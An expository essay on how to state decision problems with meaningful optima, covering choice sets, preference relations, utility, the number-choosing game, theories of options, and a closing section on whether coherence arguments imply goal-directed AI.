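# Choice sets and preferences: how to state a decision problem so that it has a meaningful optimum

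## The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem consists of a set of options and an agent's preferences over them, and solving it means finding the best option. The agent is whoever does the choosing, usually a single person. A traveller picking a holiday faces a decision problem, and so does a firm picking an investment. Decision theory studies what makes such choices rational. It mostly leaves aside whether the preferences are wise. In *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, Rubinstein (2012) allows a rational agent to have preferences that everyone else thinks are bad for him.

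In Rubinstein's description of rational choice, the agent asks what is desirable, asks what is feasible, and then chooses the most desirable of the feasible options. The last step requires definite answers to the first two, and even then there may be no single most desirable option. Nobody may have settled what the options are, or the agent may have no view on how the two that matter compare. She may also rank the options so that each has a better one above it, or be indifferent among them.

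### The choice set

The choice set is the set of mutually exclusive options open to the agent in a decision. In the lecture slides *Choice Theory*, Yildiz (2015) also requires the options to be exhaustive, so that the agent takes exactly one of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three holiday destinations: Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. The choice set is S = {A, B, C}. If the traveller could visit two cities on one trip, S would also need an element for "Amsterdam and then Bangkok", and another for staying at home if that were possible.

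Preferences normally cover more than the options in S. Yildiz stresses that they do not depend on which options are available. If the flights to Cardiff sell out, the choice set shrinks to {A, B}, but the traveller's opinion of the three cities does not change.

### Preferences

A preference compares two options, so "Cardiff is pleasant" is not a preference. "Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok" is a weak preference, which decision theorists write as C ≽ B. The other relations between two options x and y follow from asking whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x, which Rubinstein presents as an imaginary questionnaire. There are four possible pairs of answers.

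| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for x | x ≻ y |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for y | y ≻ x |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | x ∼ y |
| No | No | No comparison | x ≺≻ y |

Rubinstein does not accept the last row as an answer. His respondents may not reply "They are incomparable" or "I have no opinion", or report how strongly they feel. He points out that these restrictions are assumptions about the agent, which a reader can easily miss because they are built into the form.

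Three properties of a preference relation matter for what follows.

- Preferences are complete if the agent can compare every pair of options. In symbols: for all x and y in S, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
- They are transitive if comparisons carry over from one pair to the next. In symbols: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- They are acyclic if they contain no finite loop of strict preference. In symbols: there are no options x₁, …, xₙ such that x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁.

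Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but the converse does not hold. Rubinstein's example is an agent who prefers larger numbers but cannot tell two numbers apart unless they differ by at least 1. This agent is indifferent between 1.5 and 0.8, and between 0.8 and 0.3, yet strictly prefers 1.5 to 0.3, so the preferences are not transitive. They are still acyclic, because each step of strict preference lowers the number by at least 1.

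Loops do arise from procedures that look sensible. Suppose the traveller counts one city as better than another if it wins on two of three considerations, and ranks the cities like this:

| Consideration | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Weather | Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam |
| Food | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok |

Amsterdam beats Bangkok on price and food, Bangkok beats Cardiff on price and weather, and Cardiff beats Amsterdam on weather and food. So the traveller's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. She has compared every pair, but for each city there is another she would rather visit.

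Survey respondents often violate transitivity. Rubinstein gave 458 students a questionnaire about nine travel packages, and only 57 (12%) answered without any violations. Many of the violations involved two descriptions of the same package that differed only in the order of its features, so some of the violations came from how he described the options.

### Best and maximal options

An option is best, or an optimum, if it is at least as good as every other option in the choice set. In symbols, the best options in S are

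B(S) = {x ∈ S : x ≽ y for all y ∈ S}.

An option is maximal if the choice set contains nothing strictly preferred to it:

M(S) = {x ∈ S : there is no y ∈ S with y ≻ x}.

Every best option is maximal. If the preferences are complete, every maximal option is also best, since "y is not better than x" then means "x is at least as good as y". If the agent has left a pair uncompared, an option can be maximal without being best, because there may be no option better than it even though it is not at least as good as every other. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives a practical reason to take maximality seriously, which is that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

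### Utility and expected utility

A utility function U assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for options the agent is indifferent between. In symbols, U(x) ≥ U(y) if and only if x ≽ y. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then U(A) = 1, U(B) = 2, U(C) = 3 represents her preferences, and so does U(A) = 0, U(B) = 5, U(C) = 1,000. Rubinstein shows that applying any strictly increasing function to the numbers gives another utility function for the same preferences, and concludes that the absolute numbers are meaningless.

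A utility function of this kind is called ordinal because only the order of its values is informative. The 3 assigned to a holiday in Cardiff shows only where that holiday stands in the traveller's ranking. Utility is therefore not a resource that she can acquire and then exchange for a better hotel next year.

Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are not enough to compare risky options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory shows why. Suppose one gamble has an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But because the numbers only rank the outcomes, the top one could equally well be numbered 10 instead of 5. The second gamble's average would then be 5, making it look better than the first.

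What a comparison of gambles needs is information about the distances between outcomes. The usual method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to ask the traveller about lotteries. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1. Then u(B) must be 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility: the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In general, for a lottery L with outcomes Oₖ and probabilities pₖ,

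EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ).

The scale here is also a matter of convention. If we set the traveller's utilities for Amsterdam and Cardiff at 1 and 5, Bangkok's utility is 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

The supremum of a set of utilities is its least upper bound, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. In symbols, sup U is the smallest s such that U(x) ≤ s for all x in S. With three cities, it is the utility of the favourite. The values 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on have the supremum 1, although none of them equals 1. If, for every finite number, some utility is larger, the set has no finite supremum and the utility function is unbounded.

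### Well-posed problems

A decision problem is well-posed if its options and preferences are definite and some, but not all, of the options are optimal. A problem can fail to be well-posed in four ways.

An indefinite choice set is the most basic defect. In *My Big Numbers talk at Festivaletteratura*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes a contest in which two children have ten seconds to write down the biggest number they can. He forbids the entry "the other person's number plus 1". If both children wrote it, each number would have to be one more than the other, which is impossible, so neither child would have named a number. In an essay on the same contest, Aaronson asks for a single whole number, stated precisely enough for a mathematician to work out which number it is from the card alone. This rule ensures that every permitted entry names a definite option.

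A well-defined set of options can lack an optimum if the agent cannot compare some of them. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of course slides on Sen's theory, gives the example of a choice between saving a human life (x), winning a sum of money (y) and winning a slightly better sum (y⁺). The agent prefers y⁺ to y but cannot compare saving the life with either sum. By the definitions above, x and y⁺ are both maximal, but there is no best option. Treating the missing comparison as indifference would misdescribe the agent's preferences, because x ∼ y and y⁺ ≻ y imply y⁺ ≻ x by transitivity, and she does not prefer the slightly better sum to saving the life. An optimum can still exist when some comparisons are missing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes, someone who prefers one of five objects to all the rest does not need to rank the other four.

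In some problems, every option is best. Suppose the traveller is indifferent among the three cities, so that U(A) = U(B) = U(C). Each city is then at least as good as the others, so all three are optima, but they are trivial ones because her preferences give her no reason to choose one over another. If only two cities tied for best, she could still rule out the third. The statistician Leonard Savage excluded universal indifference from his theory of expected utility with axiom P5, which requires that f ≺ g for at least one pair of options f and g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats P5 as a structural assumption that is arguably not a requirement of rationality. On that reading, a person who is indifferent to everything makes no mistake.

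The fourth failure is a problem with no best option even though the agent can compare all the options. The loop among the three cities was one example. A problem with infinitely many options can lack a best one even without a loop, as a simple game shows.

### The number-choosing game

casebash (2016), in *The Number Choosing Game*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out the following rules. The player names any single finite number x, receives x utility, and the game ends. Infinity is not a permitted answer. The players are imaginary beings who can name a number of any length without time or effort, so fatigue gives them no reason to stop early.

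The options are definite, the preferences are complete and transitive, and there is still no best option:

1. Suppose that some finite number x is a best option.
2. Then x + 1 is also finite, so the player may name it, and it yields more utility than x, which contradicts line 1.

The phrase "receives x utility" makes utility sound like a prize, and some readers of the post took it that way. They wrote about the most utility a being could expect to use, or about going out to spend it. Richard Kennaway objected in a comment that utility only measures how much someone values an outcome. The rule therefore has to mean that the player values the outcome of naming x at x, whatever that outcome is.

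Putting a ceiling on utility does not guarantee a best option. casebash changes the rules so that the player may name any number below 100, but not 100 itself, and there is still no best option. For any permitted x, the number halfway between x and 100, (x + 100)/2, is larger than x and also permitted. A player who names 99, for example, could have named 99.9. The supremum of the payoffs is 100, but no option attains it.

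The original game does not depend on unbounded utility either, so long as only the ranking of the numbers matters. We can replace the utility x, for positive x, with x/(1 + x). Naming 1 then has utility 1/2, naming 9 has 9/10, and naming 99 has 99/100. Every value is below 1, the order is unchanged, and each number still has a better one above it. Rubinstein proves more generally that any preferences over a countable set (one whose members can be put in a numbered list) have a utility function whose values all lie between −1 and 1. The substitution would matter if the player had to compare gambles over numbers, because it changes the differences between the numbers' utilities.

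A small change to the options can restore an optimum. If the player may name only whole numbers below 100, the best option is 99.

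## Stating the options

People can usually imagine more options than they have, and they can also overlook options they do have. Either mistake can change the answer to a decision problem, but most theories of choice start with a finished list of options. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that there is little philosophical work on where such lists come from.

### From conceivable to feasible options

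To write down a choice set, start with everything the agent might want and remove what she cannot have. Vartiainen (2007), in *Microeconomic Theory*, calls the first set X, the universe of alternatives, and the second B, the feasible set. B corresponds to what the previous section called the choice set. For a shopper with income m who faces a price pₗ for each good l, X contains every bundle of goods, and

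B = {x ∈ X : Σₗ pₗxₗ ≤ m}.

A pay rise enlarges B but leaves X unchanged. In a game, each player controls only her own move, so "I play rock and you play scissors" is not one of her options, even if it is the outcome she likes best.

Skipping this step leads to absurd advice, because the expected utility formula applies to any event that has a probability. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) gives the example of someone having discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which would have a very high expected utility but which nobody can bring about today.

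The options must also exclude one another. Suppose the traveller's list contains both "fly to Bangkok" and "fly to Bangkok with insurance". She tends to forget insurance, so the first option ranks worst and the second ranks best. It follows that she ought not to fly to Bangkok, but also that she ought to, because flying there with insurance involves flying there. Replacing the first option with "fly to Bangkok without insurance" removes the contradiction. Koon (2020) uses this kind of contradiction in *Options Must Be External* to argue that options must be mutually exclusive.

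Finally, the list of options must be exhaustive. Delay and refusal are easy to forget because they do not look like answers to the question "Which city?". Suppose the airline has no seats to Cardiff today, but there is an even chance that it will release some tomorrow. Waiting a day does the traveller no harm, and all of today's options will still be available. Her utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok, 0.9 for giving up the trip and 1 for Cardiff.

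| Options on the list | Best option | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok | Bangkok | 0.75 |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, give up the trip | Give up the trip | 0.9 |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, give up the trip, wait a day | Wait a day | 0.95 |

The last figure is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9, because if no seats appear she can still give up the trip tomorrow.

She could also toss a coin. A toss between Bangkok and giving up has an expected utility of 0.825, but a toss can never do better than the better of the options it mixes. Randomising matters when someone else can anticipate the choice. Suppose a girl hides a sweet in one hand and wins if her brother picks the other. He can always tell which hand she has chosen, but he cannot predict a coin. If her only options are "left" and "right", she always loses, so both are tied for best and the optimum is trivial. Adding a coin toss to her options lets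 her win half the time and makes tossing the only best option.

Some omissions are harmless. An option that is best in a set remains best in any subset that contains it. Vartiainen derives this property from a consistency condition on choices. Crossing out Amsterdam therefore changes nothing in the table. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) points out that a walker at a junction could sit down and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. People leave this option off the list, and the omission rarely affects whether the walker should turn left or right.

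### Acts, decisions and plans

So far, an option has been anything the agent can do. This definition is too loose if she does not know what she can do. In "Options and the Subjective Ought", Hedden describes a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, but she seriously doubts that she can. She could also look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back.

Suppose fording the creek has utility 10, going upstream 6, turning back 0 and being swept away −50. Jane puts her chance of getting across at 0.6. If "ford the creek" is an option, its expected utility is 10, because the formula treats her success as certain. "Try to ford the creek" has an expected utility of 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−50) = −14. To maximize expected utility, Jane should cross under the first description and go upstream under the second.

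Hedden is concerned with what a person ought to do given her own view of the world. He sets three conditions on her options:

- She must be able to take them.
- She must believe that she is able to take them.
- They must depend only on her beliefs and desires, so that two people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

If Jane's options are all the acts she can perform, fording is one of them despite her doubts, which breaks the second condition. Hedden ascribes this view to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, although the blog post *What are our options? (again)* rejects the attribution. If a hiker's options are the acts she believes she can perform, an overconfident hiker may have an option she cannot take. If her options are the acts she knows she can perform, the third condition fails. A hiker who knows she can cross and a twin who wrongly believes she can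 would have different options, although neither could tell from her own state of mind which one she was.

Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. Jane, for example, can decide to ford the creek whether or not she would get across. This view also counts the effects of the decision itself. In another of his examples, a churchgoer believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but spares those who oversleep. "Staying at home" might look attractive to the churchgoer, since a faulty alarm clock could cause it, but "deciding to stay at home" does not.

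The theories also disagree about a professor who is invited to write an article. Suppose her utilities are 10 for accepting and writing, 0 for declining and −5 for accepting and not writing. She knows that she procrastinates, and gives herself only a 10% chance of writing the article if she accepts. Accepting then has an expected utility of 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · (−5) = −3.5.

| What counts as an option | The professor's options | Recommendation |
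|---|---|---|
| An act she can perform now | Accept; decline | Decline |
| A decision she can make now | Decide to accept; decide to accept but not write; decide to decline | Decide to decline |
| A whole plan | Accept and write; accept and not write; decline | Accept and write |

A theory that counts as an option everything the professor can do, now or later, allows both the first list and the third, so it implies both that she should decline and that she should accept. Hedden's theory gives a single list. It leaves out "decide to accept and write" if, as the philosopher Michael Bratman holds, people cannot make decisions they believe they will not carry out. Even if she could make that decision, its expected utility would be low, because she does not expect to carry it out.

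Declining may seem to excuse the professor too easily. Hedden replies that she may still deserve criticism, for being unable to control her later behaviour or for believing without good evidence that she would procrastinate. He does not think that a sequence of acts over time can itself be rational or irrational. *What Are Our Options?* is more permissive and allows sets of actions to be options if the agent can "scrupulously" secure them at the time of choice. On this view, the professor's case depends on whether she can do anything today that secures the writing.

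Koon argues that the first and third of the three conditions cannot both hold:

1. For any person at any moment, there could be a duplicate with exactly the same mental state who is about to die without warning, for example under a bus.
2. The duplicate has no time to do anything, and that includes making a decision.
3. By the first condition, the duplicate has no options.
4. By the third condition, the original person has the same options as the duplicate, so she has none either.

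Koon gives up the third condition because people plainly do have options. Defining options as decisions rather than acts does not help, because outside events can prevent a decision just as they can prevent a river crossing. Koon defines an option as a complete specification of how the agent will use every muscle and mental faculty under her control over a short interval. These options automatically exclude one another, but there are far too many to list.

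The number of options also causes trouble for decision theory. Schwarz discusses Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman can voluntarily take thousands of slightly different positions, and "he decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them. "He decides to hold the rifle at this exact angle" is precise enough, but the marksman could not say which angle he has chosen.

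Schwarz's solution is to give each choice a label that carries no information about the world. For example, a label can stand for a robot sending a particular command to its motors. The robot may believe that sending the command gives it a 0.8 chance of moving left and a 0.2 chance of staying where it is. If it learns that the floor is slippery, the probabilities change but the option remains the same.

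Schwarz thinks that ordinary descriptions of acts are good enough for everyday problems unless failure is a serious possibility or the decision has effects of its own. The description should then include "try to" or "decide to". This rule gives the right list of options for Jane and for the churchgoer without settling which theory is correct. It does not settle the professor's case, where the disagreement is about whether she may count on her own later conduct.

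### Savage's acts

Savage represents an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Schwarz illustrates this with someone who finds a berry and does not know whether it is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating it is the function that assigns "eats a blueberry" to the first state and "eats a tutsan berry" to the second. This describes the act without assuming which berry it is, as it should.

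Savage's theory includes every function from states to consequences as an act. With two states and three consequences (eating a blueberry, eating a tutsan berry and eating nothing), there are 3² = 9 acts.

| If it is a blueberry | If it is a tutsan berry | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a blueberry | Eats a tutsan berry | Yes, by eating it |
| Eats nothing | Eats nothing | Yes, by leaving it |
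| Eats a blueberry | Eats nothing | Only if she can tell the berries apart |
| Eats nothing | Eats a tutsan berry | Only if she can tell the berries apart |
| The other five combinations | | No |

In one of the five impossible acts, she eats a blueberry whichever berry it is. If eating a blueberry is her favourite consequence, this act is also the best of the nine. In any problem with a favourite consequence, the function that assigns it to every state is at least as good as every other function. An agent who took Savage's full set as her choice set would therefore always reach the same useless answer, to choose whatever is sure to give her what she wants most.

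The obvious reply is that Savage's acts are all the conceivable options, and the agent chooses only from the feasible ones. This answers the objection that the theory gives useless advice. But Savage still needs the impossible acts, because he derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among all acts, including those nobody could perform. It is hard to see what it would mean to have a preference about eating a blueberry that is really a tutsan berry.

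The difficulty does not arise if the consequences are sums of money, because a bet can pay any sum in any state. But money may leave out what the person cares about, in this case being poisoned. Jeffrey's theory instead treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, and an option as one the agent can make true, so it does not need a separate function for every combination.

### The player who never stops speaking

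The number-choosing game shows how much can depend on whether an option is on the list. Commenters on casebash's post discussed a player who speaks the number aloud and receives the utility only on finishing. The game compensates the player for any time this takes. A player who says "nine" n times and then stops receives 10ⁿ − 1, so three nines are worth 999.

An anonymous commenter argued that it is rational never to stop, since anyone who stops could have had more by going on. Another commenter, Slider, answered that a player who never stops never receives anything, and so does worse than someone who names a two-digit number. Slider compared the player to a merchant who cares only about wine but spends all his time buying wheat for $5 and selling it for $10. The merchant gets no wine unless he eventually buys some, however much he earns. The anonymous commenter replied that time in the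 game never ends, so there is no moment at which anyone can give the player a score of zero.

The argument for never stopping is that n + 1 nines are better than n nines, for every n. This is a comparison of each stopping point with the next. "Never stop" is not one of the options compared, so the argument does not show that it is better than anything.

The rules have to say whether speaking forever is allowed and, if it is, how the player ranks it against stopping.

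| Rule on speaking forever | Result |
|---|---|
| Not allowed | There is no best option and no maximal option |
| Allowed, with utility 0 | There is still no best or maximal option, and speaking forever is worse than saying "nine" once |
| Allowed, but not comparable with stopping | Speaking forever is the only maximal option, and there is no best option |
| Allowed, and better than every finite number | Speaking forever is the best option |

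The original game belongs in the first row, because the player must name a finite number and one who never finishes has not done so. Casebash says that in the spoken version a player who never stops never gains any utility, which fits the second row. The third row is closest to the anonymous commenter's claim that nobody can ever assess the player. It would make speaking forever maximal, but only because no other option can be compared with it. The fourth row would justify the advice never to stop, but Slider points out that the game does not offer infinite utility.

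The player can value the outcome "speaks forever and receives nothing" without waiting for it to end, so the lack of a final moment does not require the third row. A player who cares only about the payment would naturally rank this outcome equal to receiving nothing, but the rules should state this ranking.

Speaking forever raises a further problem when the number must be below 100. One commenter proposed naming 99.999…, with the nines repeating forever, but another pointed out that this equals 100, which the rules forbid.

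### Deciding how to decide

Thinking takes time and effort, so an agent also has to choose whether to think for longer. Savage noticed in 1967 that his theory has no place for this choice. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π must work out the digit to comply with the theory, even if the work costs more than the prize is worth.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, gives an example with two actions. The first pays $100. The second pays $200, unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. Suppose the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, and cares only about expected money. Both actions are then worth $100 to her. If she first finds out whether the number is prime, she can take the better action, which is worth ½ · 100 + ½ · 200 = $150 before costs. If the calculation costs less than $50, the best option is to calculate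 first and then choose, which was not on the original list.

If "calculate first" is added to the list, the agent may not know how long the calculation will take, or whether her calculator can do it. She could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but then she has to decide whether the book is worth buying. Each new way of resolving her uncertainty is another option she may be uncertain about, so the list never seems to be complete. If a theorist stops at some level and assumes that the agent chooses perfectly there, it is unclear why the agent could not choose perfectly at the level below.

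Lipman asks whether a set of options can already contain every way of thinking further. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about the options in a set O, and let D(U(O)) be the set of options she has when she can try to resolve that uncertainty, including acting at once. The list is complete if

O = D(U(O)).

To find such a set, he starts with the actions and adds procedures for choosing among them, then procedures for choosing among those procedures, and so on. Including all the finite levels is not always enough. A procedure might use a calculation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, so that it belongs to no finite level even though each of its steps does.

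Lipman therefore continues beyond the finite levels and proves that the sets stop growing if the sequence is long enough. The proof needs a limit on how much of the agent's uncertainty a single calculation can resolve, though the limit may be infinite. The theorist builds the sequence to describe the agent's options, so she does not have to think through it herself. The theorist can then assume without contradiction that she chooses the option that seems best to her. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser had studied the regress in a 1988 paper, and Lipman notes that their approach and conclusions are quite different from his.

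The theorem establishes that a complete set exists but gives no method for constructing one for a given problem. It takes the agent's perceptions as given, though these may be badly wrong. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent never removes all her doubts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one of the options will seem best. It places almost no restrictions on the utilities, and an infinite set of procedures can lack an optimum, just as there is no largest finite number.

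Lipman's set can also include procedures that calculate forever and never choose an action. His results hold without them, but a theorist who includes them has to assign them a value, just as with the player who never stops speaking.

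## Stating what the preferences rank

A traveller who has listed her options still has to say what she is ranking. "A week in Cardiff" could mean the week alone, or the week together with how she came to choose it and what she gave up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an outcome as an object of non-instrumental preference, something the agent cares about for its own sake. An outcome's description should therefore include everything the agent cares about.

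The entry's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She will end up wet (utility 0), dry but encumbered (5), or dry with her hands free (10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 · 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the chance of rain were only 0.4, leaving it would have an expected utility of 6, so she should leave it. If the outcomes were just "wet" and "dry", taking the umbrella would be better whenever there was any chance of rain, because the description would leave out the nuisance of carrying it.

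### Culmination and comprehensive outcomes

In his 1997 paper on the act of choice, Sen uses the term culmination outcome for what the agent ends up with. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, such as who made the choice and what else was on offer.

One of his examples is a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host told her to sit in it. Left to herself, she takes a less comfortable chair, because she does not want to rush for the best one. If the outcomes are only seats, she seems to turn down the seat she prefers. If they also include who chose the seat, her ranking is straightforward:

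host gives her the best chair ≻ she takes an ordinary chair ≻ she takes the best chair.

The top outcome depends on the host, so it is not one of her options. She picks the better of the two outcomes she can bring about.

Sen's other example is someone who prefers mangoes to apples but will not take the last mango from a basket, although she would be pleased if another person insisted she have it. Suppose the basket contains two mangoes, m and n, and plenty of apples, and she takes m. On another evening, someone takes n before the basket reaches her, so she takes an apple.

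| In the basket | She takes | Preference between culmination outcomes | Preference between comprehensive outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, n and apples | m | m ≻ apple | Mango with one left over ≻ apple |
| m and apples | Apple | Apple ≻ m | Apple ≻ last mango |

The third column breaks the rule that an option that is best in a set remains best in any subset containing it. Preferences like these are menu-dependent, meaning they vary with the options on offer. In the fourth column she has a single ranking, represented by utilities of 2 for a mango with one left over, 1 for an apple and 0 for the last mango.

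Under the finer description, "take m and leave a mango" is an option only with the first basket, and "take m as the last mango" is an option only with the second. The smaller choice set is no longer a subset of the larger one, so the rule no longer applies and her choices don't violate it.

Comprehensive outcomes also let preferences reflect moral rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the description of a lie's outcome can include that the agent lied, and can distinguish her lies from other people's. Expected utility theory can then represent someone who would accept a loss to avoid telling a lie herself, even if she knows that another person will tell it instead.

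### The cost of a fine description

Suppose an agent owns an object A. It swaps A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and pays one cent each time. If each swap shows a strict preference, then the agent's preferences form a cycle, with B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C. The agent has A again but is three cents poorer. A trader could repeat the sequence and collect three cents every round, which is why philosophers call such an agent a money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the money pump as an argument for transitivity, on the grounds that the agent ends up worse off by its own standards.

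Now let the description of each object include its place in the sequence. A₀ is A at the start, B₁ is B after one swap, C₂ is C after two and A₃ is A after C. All that the swaps show is

A₃ ≻ C₂ ≻ B₁ ≻ A₀.

This ranking contains no cycle, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent it. The agent has done well by this ranking, since it paid three cents and got its favourite outcome. If it repeats the swaps, it ends up with A₆, which is another new outcome, so no sequence of swaps returns it to an earlier outcome.

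The complaint that the agent paid for nothing assumes that A₃ and A₀ are the same apart from the three cents. The money-pump argument depends on this assumption, which does not follow from logic alone. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that the conclusions of money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

Sen himself warned, in an example about a Dr. Chang, that including the act of choice in the description makes the axioms trivially satisfied, meaning that nothing anyone could do would violate them. The method that makes the mango-lover consistent also makes the swapper consistent, although most people would want to say that only one of them is making a mistake.

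### A utility function for any behaviour

The same trick works for everything an agent might do. Let a history be a full record of what happens, including the agent's actions. A policy fixes what the agent does after every possible history up to that point. Take any policy π and define a utility function over complete histories:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

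1. An agent that follows π always produces a history with utility 1, however events outside its control turn out. So EU(π) = 1.
2. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy has a higher expected utility than π. Therefore π is optimal.
3. A policy that has a probability q of departing from π at some point has an expected utility of 1 − q, so it is worse than π if q is above 0.

Whether the policy is that of a careful investor or of a robot that only twitches, it is optimal under its own utility function. By line 3, the optimum is not trivial, since it excludes every policy that might act differently. But an observer can write down this utility function only after listing what the agent does, so the function adds nothing to the list.

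The function is also useless for prediction. Suppose an agent makes twenty choices between left and right, and an observer has seen nineteen of them. One utility function assigns 1 to the sequence made up of those nineteen choices followed by "left", and 0 to every other sequence of twenty choices. Another does the same for the nineteen choices followed by "right". Both functions fit everything the agent has done so far, but they predict different twentieth choices.

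### From coherence to goals

The construction has become important in a dispute about advanced AI. Preferences are coherent, in the vocabulary of this dispute, if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version has four:

- Completeness and transitivity, as defined earlier.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
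- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

They proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function represents them through expected utility.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently optimized agent will appear coherent to humans, because strong optimization should remove any behaviour that is plainly worse than an easily available alternative. Many readers took this to mean that such an agent would also have goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed agents as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

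Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, objected to the step from coherence to goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximizes some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.

It follows that an agent can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. The twitching robot is an example.

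In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo examines what the outcomes would have to be for the step to work. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time among outcomes, only one of which will occur. Yudkowsky's claim concerns behaviour over time, so applying the axioms to it requires deciding what counts as an outcome when the agent makes a series of choices.

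If an agent's preferences rank whole histories of the universe, no series of choices can be incoherent. In Ngo's example, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent ranks histories, the trip shows only that it likes histories in which it travels in a circle.

The trip looks different if the outcomes are states of the world at an instant. Let v(F), v(J) and v(B) be the dollar values the agent places on being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. Since it could have stayed where it was each time, its payments imply

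v(J) − 50 ≥ v(F), v(B) − 50 ≥ v(J), v(F) − 50 ≥ v(B).

Adding the three inequalities gives −150 ≥ 0, so no such values exist.

Ngo argues that describing preferences as rankings of the world's state at a single moment leaves out too much. An author might reasonably want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Her preference is about the whole history, and the state of the world in the final year may not show whether anyone read the book in earlier years.

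Ngo also argues that the states are described in too much detail to form a loop. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey. Strictly speaking, she has arrived in a different state, F′, so the contradiction disappears again. People normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would call the choices inconsistent, even though she now has a memory of refusing as well as an ice cream. But an agent can care about that memory without violating any theorem. To find incoherence, an observer must group states by the features that humans consider important.

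In a note added later, Ngo says he is no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence are useful, though he still endorses the post's overall argument. His main point, that an observer needs a reason to treat two situations as the same, does not depend on either definition.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but replies that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace argues that the coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents to become more coherent. An agent that cares about outcomes has an incentive to remove its inconsistencies, and its makers and competitors add to the pressure. A related reply is that if developers reward an AI system for its results, training will tend to remove a habit of going round in circles, even though some utility function ranks that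 behavior first.

These are claims about how agents arise and what developers want from them. They may well be true of systems that developers train for results, but then the training is the evidence for goals. An agent that valued the circles would satisfy the axioms equally well.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* builds a concern for results into its set-up by assigning value only to the state at a final time T. Every action has a deterministic effect. Suppose the swapper is in this setting, with free swaps, and at the last step would exchange A for B, B for C or C for A, whichever it held, although it could keep what it had. These choices are optimal only if v(B) ≥ v(A), v(C) ≥ v(B) and v(A) ≥ v(C), so the three values must be equal.

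So the restriction does rule out some explanations, because the swapper cannot be pursuing any of the three objects. An observer needs more than one history to show this, because she has to know what the agent would do when holding each object. She can never rule out that the agent does not care how things end.

### A reward of zero everywhere

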